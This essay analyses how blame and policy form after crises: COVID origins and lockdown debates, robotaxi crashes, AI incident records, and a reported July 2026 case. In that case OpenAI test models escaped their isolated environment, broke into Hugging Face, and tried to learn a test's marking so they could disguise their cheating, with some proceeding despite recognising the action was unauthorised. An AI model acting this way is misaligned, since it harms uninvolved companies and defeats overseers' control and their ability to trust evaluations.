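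Three weeks later Fauci's former adviser David Morens pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States, as Etzel (2026) reported in *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*. In emails published in 2024, Morens had boasted that he knew how to make messages disappear before officials could search for them under freedom of information law. Hiding emails gives people a good reason to distrust officials who deny that a laboratory leaked the virus, but it is not evidence of a leak.

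The scientists who condemned the lab-leak theory in 2020 were probably right about where the virus came from, but they were wrong to treat the possibility of an accident as a conspiracy theory before anyone had investigated it. Their opponents still use that mistake against them.

### The argument over lockdowns

On 4 October 2020 three professors, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, published the Great Barrington Declaration. They argued that lockdowns were doing great harm, especially to children and the poor. They proposed "focused protection", in which governments would shield old and vulnerable people while everyone else returned to normal life and built up immunity by catching the virus.

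Ten days later, 31 scientists replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, which made three main objections.

- Vulnerable people made up as much as 30 per cent of the population in some places, and nobody knew how to isolate so many from everyone else.
- Immunity from infection might not last, so epidemics could keep returning.
- Uncontrolled spread would overwhelm hospitals and leave some younger people with long illnesses.

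One signatory, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, later signed the *Science* letter about the origin of the virus, so the same expert could defend the majority view on one question and challenge it on another.

The memorandum harshly criticized the proposal, calling the declaration's approach a "dangerous fallacy". Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), was more personal in private. In an email to Fauci and others on 8 October, he called the three professors "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "quick and devastating published take down" of their premises. He wanted a rebuttal, not a ban, and he told the *Washington Post* much the same thing that month. Officials who think a proposal will kill people ought to say so. But the NIH pays for much of American medical research, so scientists who wanted grants had reason to notice whom its director called fringe.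 The emails do not show that officials commissioned the memorandum or cut anyone's funding.

The American health secretary met the three professors the day after they published, and one of Trump's advisers shared many of their views. The White House welcomed their position even though it was unpopular among public health experts, so they do not fit the usual picture of lone dissenters facing the government.

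Social media companies did restrict them. YouTube removed a video of all three advising Florida's governor, because of what they said about children and masks, and Twitter limited the reach of Bhattacharya's posts. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff joined a lawsuit accusing federal officials of pushing the companies to censor critics. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs could not bring the case because they had not shown that officials had caused the restrictions, so it did not decide whether officials had gone too far.

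Later events went against the professors' main proposal. Five weeks after the declaration, Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked, so many people who avoided infection that winter could get protection without catching the disease first. New variants then infected people who had already recovered. Sweden, which never had a strict lockdown, meant to protect its care homes but failed to do so in the first wave. The professors had a stronger case on the costs of lockdowns. Long school closures set many children back. Sweden kept schools open for younger children and had fewer excess deaths over the whole pandemic than most of Europe, though its neighbours did better in 2020. Collins admitted in 2023 that people in public health had put almost no value on the disruption to people's lives.

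Trump made Bhattacharya director of the NIH in 2025. We can't tell from that promotion, or from Twitter's treatment of him, whether focused protection would have worked.

### Threats against scientists

In 2021, the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about Covid-19. It found that 22 per cent had received threats of physical or sexual violence and 15 per cent had received death threats. *Science* sent a survey to 9,585 researchers who had published on the disease. Only 510 replied, and 38 per cent of them reported some form of attack, from insults to death threats.

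People who had suffered abuse were probably more likely to respond, so these percentages may be too high for scientists in general. The lowest possible figure for the *Science* sample is about 2 per cent, or almost 200 researchers, which assumes that nobody who ignored the survey had been attacked.

Abuse came from more than one camp. Gupta described insults and threats after the Great Barrington Declaration, and Redfield described the same after he spoke about a possible laboratory origin. Kristian Andersen, who led the "Proximal Origin" paper, received death threats from people who thought he was covering up a leak. In Belgium, the virologist Marc Van Ranst, who supported restrictions, spent weeks in hiding with his family in 2021 because a soldier with stolen weapons was looking for him.

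In *Nature*'s survey, the scientists who were attacked most often were also the most likely to say that the experience had made them less willing to talk to the media. Fear of attack is a more direct reason for silence than the fear of isolation that Noelle-Neumann described. A scientist may know that most people agree with her and still keep quiet because she is afraid of one opponent who knows her address.

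### Why so many deaths led to so little prevention

The American government provided about $4.6 trillion in relief during the pandemic. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and other preparations. Congress never funded most of this plan, which would have cost about 1.4 per cent as much as the relief. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics would take another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. A new Pandemic Fund had raised only about $3 billion in total by the end of 2024.

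Governments did adopt a WHO pandemic agreement in May 2025, which commits them to share information about new diseases faster and distribute vaccines more fairly. But it cannot take effect until they agree on terms for sharing virus samples and the benefits that come from them. According to Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025), they were expected to settle those terms in 2026. The United States stayed out of the agreement and left the WHO in January 2026.

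In Kingdon's terms, the problem was obvious and the proposals were ready, but the political will had gone. One reason is that the pandemic was so drawn out. After a reactor explodes, legislators can act while people are still shocked, but by the autumn of 2021 Americans had lived with Covid-19 for a year and a half, and many wanted to stop thinking about it. Governments had also just shown that they could produce vaccines in under a year, which may have made further preparation seem less urgent.

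Another reason is that people came to resent the response as well as the disease. Someone who had lost a business in a lockdown, or a job for refusing a vaccine, could take "preparedness" to mean repeating the same measures. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* suggests that doubts about whether democratic institutions could cope may also have grown as the crisis went on.

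Trust in science and vaccines fell in several countries. The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in October 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported that belief in the importance of childhood vaccines declined in 52 of the 55 countries it examined. It fell by more than a third in Japan and South Korea but held steady or rose in China, India and Mexico. Among American children starting school, measles vaccination fell from about 95 per cent before the pandemic to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25. Misinformation and missed appointments also contributed, so officials' mistakes don't explain the whole decline.

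In August 2025 the US health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that was quickest to produce in 2020. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at Dartmouth College, told NPR that the country is less prepared for a pandemic than it was in 2019. Her field is losing money, which could influence her view, but the cancelled vaccine projects support it.

### When nobody can settle the cause

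Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues (2025), in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic*, blame the dispute over the origin for part of this failure. All four worked on the "Proximal Origin" paper, so they are defending themselves as well as their field. They are right that the dispute has taken up a great deal of political attention, but governments have still acted, choosing reforms that suit the origin story they prefer. In May 2025 Trump restricted funding for risky experiments on viruses, which makes most sense if a laboratory was to blame. China banned the eating of most wild land animals in February 2020, and its officials later suggested that the virus had come from abroad.

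Both measures could be worthwhile whatever happened in Wuhan, because laboratories and animal markets can each start a pandemic. Jesse Bloom, a virologist who organised the *Science* letter with Chan and others, argues for reducing both risks while the investigation continues. This is sensible but politically difficult, because supporting the other side's reform can look like admitting they were right about the cause.

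AI could make a cause even harder to establish. Suppose a man releases an engineered virus, and police find that he had asked an AI model for help with the laboratory work. They might prove that he did it but never learn whether he would have succeeded without the model. The developer would say that the same advice was in textbooks, while its critics would say that he had lacked the necessary skill until he used the model. After a cyberattack, investigators might not even be able to establish who was responsible, because an accused government could deny involvement and refuse access to its computers, as China refused access to its laboratory records.

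Legislators could act before anyone had established how much an AI model had contributed to the disaster. Companies that make DNA to order could check every customer and sequence, which would make a biological attack harder with or without AI. Hospitals could fix known software flaws regardless of who had exploited them. Rules for AI models would be more contentious, since the case for them would depend partly on the model's contribution. The developer's logs would be the best evidence of that, so a law requiring developers to keep them and give them to an independent investigator would have to be in force before the disaster. Experts who made early public statements would also need to disclose any money they had received from the developer or its rivals. Daszak's connection to Wuhan would have done much less damage if readers of *The Lancet* had known about it from the start.

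## Robotaxi crashes and other harms blamed on AI

Investigators may never learn how Covid-19 began, but they can usually reconstruct a self-driving car crash almost second by second, because the car records what its sensors detected and how its software reacted. These crashes are a better guide to whom people would blame after a large AI disaster than to how frightened they would be, because each crash has harmed only one or a few people.

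### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so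 it never predicted her path correctly. It registered that a collision was imminent about a second before the impact, too late for the car to stop. Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard in that situation and relied on the safety driver instead.

Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. When Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with slight variations, its system prevented 17 of the collisions.

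The safety driver was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. At 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres a second, the car travelled more than 100 metres between first detecting Herzberg and hitting her. An alert driver needs roughly 60 metres to react and stop from that speed. People can't see as far at night as the car's sensors can, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

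The board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on Uber. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by a company that had not made safety its top priority.

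There had been many warnings before the fatal crash. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months. Most were minor, but in one a safety driver had to take control to avoid a head-on collision. Arizona officials had collected no safety data from the companies testing there.

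The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages. But "probable cause" sounds like a verdict, and news organisations treated it as one. AZPM, an Arizona public broadcaster, reported in its headline that a distracted driver had caused the crash, while Insurance Journal named Uber first.

Herzberg herself was the first to be blamed. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road. Uber settled with her family within two weeks. A year later an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. Police said she had been watching a television show, while her lawyers said she had been checking work messages and only listening to the show. She pleaded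 guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Moral crumple zones

Vasquez was what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such people to the front of a car, which manufacturers design to buckle in a crash so that the people inside survive. Blaming them protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where many early accounts blamed the operators for not noticing the open valve, although an indicator light on their panel had suggested that it was shut.

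Vasquez fits the description only partly. Uber had given her a job that people do badly, because anyone watching a machine that nearly always works tends to stop paying attention. Engineers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB faulted Uber for doing too little about it. Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one several months before the crash. But Vasquez could have braked at any moment, which gave her more control than the Three Mile Island operators had. It was reasonable to hold her partly responsible, but it is harder to justify charging her and nobody else.

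Criminal law makes this outcome likely. A prosecutor can show a jury a video of a driver looking down, but proving that any one engineer or manager committed a crime is much harder when dozens of them shaped the design. Civil courts can assign each party a share of the responsibility. In 2019 a driver in Florida using Tesla's Autopilot system bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car killed a young woman standing by the road. In 2025 a jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

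Companies and governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop" when they adopt AI, which can create new crumple zones. Suppose a power company's AI system recommends hundreds of switching operations a night, and a technician has ten seconds to reject each one. The technician approves a bad recommendation, and a city loses power in a heatwave. The log would show that the technician approved the fatal command, but probably not who set the ten-second limit.

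### Cruise and the incomplete account

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and drove away. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM). The car braked but still hit her. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

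Cruise's first public statements described the other driver and the braking but left out the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown its officials only the part of the video before the taxi moved again, and that they had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials over poor internet connections and had not mentioned the dragging.

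On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

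The driver who had set off the crash and fled soon dropped out of the public argument. This was partly Cruise's fault, because its omission gave journalists and regulators a second, more interesting story. The Spanish government had made a similar mistake after the Madrid bombings, when its false account did more damage than its first wrong guess. But the regulator also objected to how the car had behaved, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had disclosed everything on the first day.

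The absence of a safety driver may also have mattered. In Tempe the police, the prosecutors and the NTSB could all point to a person in the front seat. In San Francisco nobody was in that seat, and the blame went to the company. Two crashes can't establish a rule, but they suggest that companies lose their best protection against blame when they remove people from automated systems.

### Did the firm or the technology pay?

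Uber stopped all its road tests after the Tempe crash, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing there. By late May it had closed its Arizona programme for good, as METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018) noted. Uber resumed tests in Pittsburgh that December, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving programme to Aurora, another self-driving company. The crash was only one reason for the sale, because the programme had been losing large sums for years and the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's taxi business.

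AZPM reported that the crash had also forced other companies to slow down, but the delay was short. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, launched a paid taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs less than nine months after Herzberg's death, not far from where she died. When California suspended Cruise in 2023, it let Waymo keep driving on the same streets. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and about 400,000 in early 2026.

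Regulators therefore punished the firms involved, but the public grew more wary of self-driving cars in general. The American Automobile Association found that the share of drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in the spring of 2018, and was still 61 per cent in 2025. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned an empty Waymo taxi, although Waymo had nothing to do with the Cruise crash. Waymo kept operating despite this opposition, because it needed only a minority of people to want a ride and a few regulators to allow it.

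Waymo could also point to a 2025 study in which its researchers reported that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on similar roads. In late 2025 the company issued a recall after several of its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, but it fixed the software and stayed in business.

Some people expect a much broader reaction to an AI disaster. *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, by Tangermann, quotes the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who argues that the burning of the airship *Hindenburg* in 1937 destroyed interest in airships worldwide, and that "a similar moment is a real risk for AI". Airships were easier to abandon than robotaxis because passengers could soon cross the Atlantic by aeroplane instead, and no rival company had a fleet of airships with a good safety record.

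A rival to the company behind an AI disaster would want to be seen as distinct from it, as Waymo was from Uber. This would be easier if the rival could publish figures that outsiders trusted, and harder if its product used the same underlying model as the one that failed. A regulator could distinguish between firms after a single death in Tempe, but after a disaster that killed thousands, it might suspend the whole industry first and consider the differences between firms later.

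### Who answers for an AI incident

Officials investigate robotaxi crashes, but for most harms involving AI, the only public record is news reports. The AI Incident Database collects these reports, which volunteers and editors have submitted since 2019. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses the database to study who responds after an incident.

The researchers downloaded all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. They sorted the incidents by who had been harmed and by whether anyone knew who had developed the system and who had put it into use. They then read the reports on the 48 incidents to which the database's editors had attached a response. Finally, they compared incidents that had drawn a response with similar ones that had not.

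A response was supposed to be a public, official statement from the developer or deployer, but only 5 of the 163 reports that the editors had tagged as responses met this definition. None of the five explained what the company had learned or what it would do differently. Most of the rest recorded quotations that reporters had obtained or the reactions of victims, parents and legislators. The quotations often shifted the blame. When a system for predicting sepsis in hospital patients made many more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that hospitals could adjust it themselves.

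One might expect more responses when everyone knows which company was responsible, but the database shows the reverse.

| Who developed and deployed the system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a response | Chance of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation | 45% | 33% | About 4% |
| Nobody knows | 9% | 29% | About 16% |
| All other incidents | 46% | 38% | About 4% |

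Most incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, which are fake images, videos or voices made with AI. In 2023, for example, pupils at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The police could not recover any of the images. Parents organised meetings, one of the girls started a charity and lobbied in Washington, and politicians from both parties proposed new laws. Richards and colleagues think people mobilised because the victims had no other remedy.

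That explanation is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. The editors began tagging responses only in 2023, just as deepfakes were becoming common, so older incidents were less likely to be tagged. The tags also mix company statements with the reactions of outraged parents, so a high score for deepfakes means that other people demanded action, not that anyone accepted responsibility. The researchers warn that the database relies on English-language news and a few prolific contributors, and does not represent AI harms in general.

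Their comparisons of individual cases are more informative. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, and Microsoft responded with a blog post. When one of its systems later harmed another organisation, Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month. Governments that used AI attracted surprisingly little criticism, even over wrongful arrests. Detroit's police changed their facial recognition rules only after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

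The database also contains 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes. Journalists covering accidents with self-driving systems usually blame the human operator, as Elish would predict, but they were more likely to blame Tesla when its cars ran into parked police cars and fire engines. A reader can blame one such crash on a careless driver, but by the third the car itself looks like the problem. A single AI disaster would not reveal such a pattern unless someone had recorded the smaller failures that came before it.

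In Westfield, legislators focused on the people who make fake images and paid little attention to the social media companies that let them stay anonymous. Richards and colleagues see this as a gap in the debate. Congress partly addressed it in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

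### The outages of November 2026

People may also suspect AI when something else is to blame. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, computer failures disrupted Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The failures drew attention to AI, which was reasonable because AI models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests earlier that year. But the Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

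Coincidence is a more plausible explanation for a cluster of outages than it sounds. Suppose that outages large enough to make national news happen independently, once a week on average. The chance of five or more in any given week is then about 0.4 per cent, so such a week would occur about once every five years. The true rate is uncertain, and a higher one would make clusters more common.

The Associated Press did report an indirect connection. AI was finding so many software flaws that organisations were rushing to fix them, and a rushed fix can itself bring a system down. The director of national intelligence said such a fix caused the National Security Agency's outage. This kind of failure is not new. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and many people at first assumed it was a cyberattack.

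Suppose an AI model found a flaw in a hospital's software, and a rushed fix shut down the computers and patients died. "AI caused it" would be true in one sense but misleading, because the flaw would have been there anyway, and criminals with their own models might have found it next. Banning the use of AI to search for flaws would leave hospitals with the same flaws and less warning of them. Testing fixes before installing them and keeping paper records in case the computers fail would protect patients better than a ban.

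Officials who deny a link to AI can also be wrong, particularly in the first week, and some of the companies involved in November sell AI. A company's statement that it has found "no evidence" after three days of investigating is less reliable than the same statement from an outside investigator after three months. Aviation accidents routinely get that kind of outside investigation. No American agency has the same duty to investigate computer failures, so the public has to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts.

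## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the political response

The public also had to rely on companies' own accounts in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its AI models could hack. Without being told to, the models left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) describes this as the first verified public case of AI models carrying out such an attack on an uninvolved company by themselves. The break-in injured nobody, so it was a warning rather than a disaster.

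### How the story came out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous AI system that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models, and it had told the police. It did not know whose AI was responsible, and wrongly suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable model without safeguards.

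OpenAI did not initially know the source of the attack either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any OpenAI data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alert two days later led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own models, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July.

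Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events without learning who was behind them. This became known only because OpenAI found the evidence in its own systems and published it. No federal law required that disclosure, and Covino and colleagues think the incident was probably too minor to trigger the reporting rules in state AI laws. For five days, a politician could have blamed a foreign government or a freely downloadable model, and nobody outside OpenAI could have disproved it.

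Further details came out slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date, and that its president had avoided journalists' questions. On 28 July OpenAI said its models had also breached four other services. Hugging Face published a long report the next day, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted with OpenAI's short update. Two OpenAI employees gave a much fuller account at a security conference on 5 August, and a video of their talk spread widely. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that many people found the talk unsettling, but many also praised OpenAI's candour.

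OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. The same day, at OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, which covered only the week of 7 to 13 July. They found that the models already had a way to produce the answers to a test and were mainly trying to learn how it was marked, so that they could disguise their cheating. Most early news reports had said that the models broke in to steal the answers.

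OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also disclosed that one of its teams had noticed some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how much it mattered. A warning about a faulty valve was similarly lost before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Similar incidents soon emerged at OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its records after the July disclosure and found three cases of its models entering outside systems during tests. It had disclosed a fourth by 9 September, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had done the same, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. None of these developers could easily present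 itself as the more careful company, the way Waymo could after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, so it became harder to treat the problem as one company's carelessness.

### What each side took from it

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who had already called for a law to slow AI development, responded by demanding mandatory safety tests and disclosure of security incidents (Washington Examiner, *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, 2026). Peter Wallich, who used to work for Britain's AI Security Institute, pointed out that most existing rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. His criticism fits this incident, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

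Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saw the incident as an argument for openness. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes him as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". When his staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safeguards blocked them because requests to study an attack look much like requests to prepare one. They instead used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model.

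Delangue therefore argued that defenders need open models without restrictions. His company's business depends on open models, but the problem he described was real. Unrestricted models are one way to solve it, but they would also help attackers. Covino and colleagues instead suggest giving government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure special access to the strongest commercial models.

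OpenAI argued in its first announcement that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Hugging Face's experience partly supports this, since it had used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. That is a reason to develop such models, but it does not excuse testing them without enough supervision.

People also argued about the Chinese model. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, quote Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who wanted the United States to support open models that could compete with China's. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models, and said they would then have to defend people who could no longer use those models to defend themselves. President Donald Trump opposed slowing AI development because he thought China would gain an advantage. The incident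 offers little evidence for or against that view, because it showed that American companies had trouble controlling their models, but not how quickly China would catch up if they paused.

Some people doubted that the models were the main problem. Jake Williams, a security researcher, suspected that OpenAI had failed to secure its laboratory, and called its claim that the test was highly isolated "either a cop out or a marketing strategy". This was careful dissent about where the blame belonged, and OpenAI's own report partly supports it. The company already monitored its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

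But OpenAI's records show that some of the models noted the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. Better security could have stopped the break-in but would not have changed the models' inclinations.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of the few people who visibly changed position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes him as a leading supporter of faster development. After the incident, he said the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to adapt. OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The pause was expensive, which makes his change of mind more convincing than a statement alone would. But a company that has had to slow down also has an obvious interest in its rivals slowing down.

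### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international system that could slow AI development. More than 1,200 people signed it, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The signatories argued that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing whatever the other does, because it can win the market if its rival slows and would lose by slowing if its rival races. Both therefore race and end up with the result they like less. A binding agreement would solve the problem if each company could check that the other was complying. The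 objection about China is that an American law would bind only American companies.

The incident probably did not prompt the letter, though it gave the letter a striking example. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and collecting more than a thousand signatures takes time. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. The government had begun to worry in April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find serious flaws in widely used software. In early June, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for testing such models before release, but his order ruled out using the system to require licences.

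OpenAI's staff were freer to discuss policy than the incident. A former employee told Fortune that friends at the company had become tight-lipped and had probably been told not to talk. A spiral of silence explains this poorly, because many others in the industry were openly calling for a slowdown. Employees could lose their jobs for revealing unpublished details of a security breach, which is a much greater risk than signing a letter with a thousand others.

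### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, the same month as a resignation and public warnings about human extinction. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed him.

In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law for the most advanced AI companies. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

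Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic before the July incident, saying that the company used fear to win rules that only large companies could follow.

Sacks has a point that established companies could best afford such rules. A start-up far behind the leaders would be exempt, but one that was catching up would have to pay for assessments and wait between models, just as the established companies would. But the waiting period would also slow Anthropic's own research, and by November four major developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, so Amodei was not inventing the danger. A company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs, so deciding whether the public needs it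 requires examining the rule itself.

### The midterm elections and the bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026, but the incident probably had little to do with it. Shortly before the election, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that candidates who campaigned on AI talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

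*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the publication Transformer, found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, though, and groups that favoured stricter safety rules did well. Transformer expected the new Congress to be much more likely to pass a strong AI law, but Trump would still have to sign it.

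A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, was already written before OpenAI's admission and would make developers disclose risks. By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but neither they nor the earlier draft had become law.

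Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would not have prevented the July break-in, because the models caused it during internal tests. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, fits the incident best. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, they would begin in the autumn of 2028, more than two years after OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems.

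### What the polls can show

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. On its own, this figure does not show that the July incident had frightened the country, because pollsters had already been asking about the end of humanity and the answers depended heavily on the question. The table compares the September figure with a YouGov survey from March and with polls that Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, and YouGov (2026) reported around the beginning of June.

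| Date in 2026 | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Whether people were concerned that a technology would end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| 29 May–1 June | Whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligent AI | 22% agreed, 50% disagreed |
| 29 May–3 June | Whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct | 27% of voters said likely |
| September | Whether people were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

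The September question was bound to get a higher number, because people can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it unlikely. Whatever their fears, only 6 per cent of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. Opinion can also shift without a dramatic event. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June 2025.

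Asking the same question again is a better way to measure change. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55 per cent expected more harm (Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026)), and in September, 53 per cent. If each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the difference would be about 4 points (√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2), so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. That range excludes a large rise, but the question is about daily life, and someone newly worried about AI escaping human control might have given the same answer as before.

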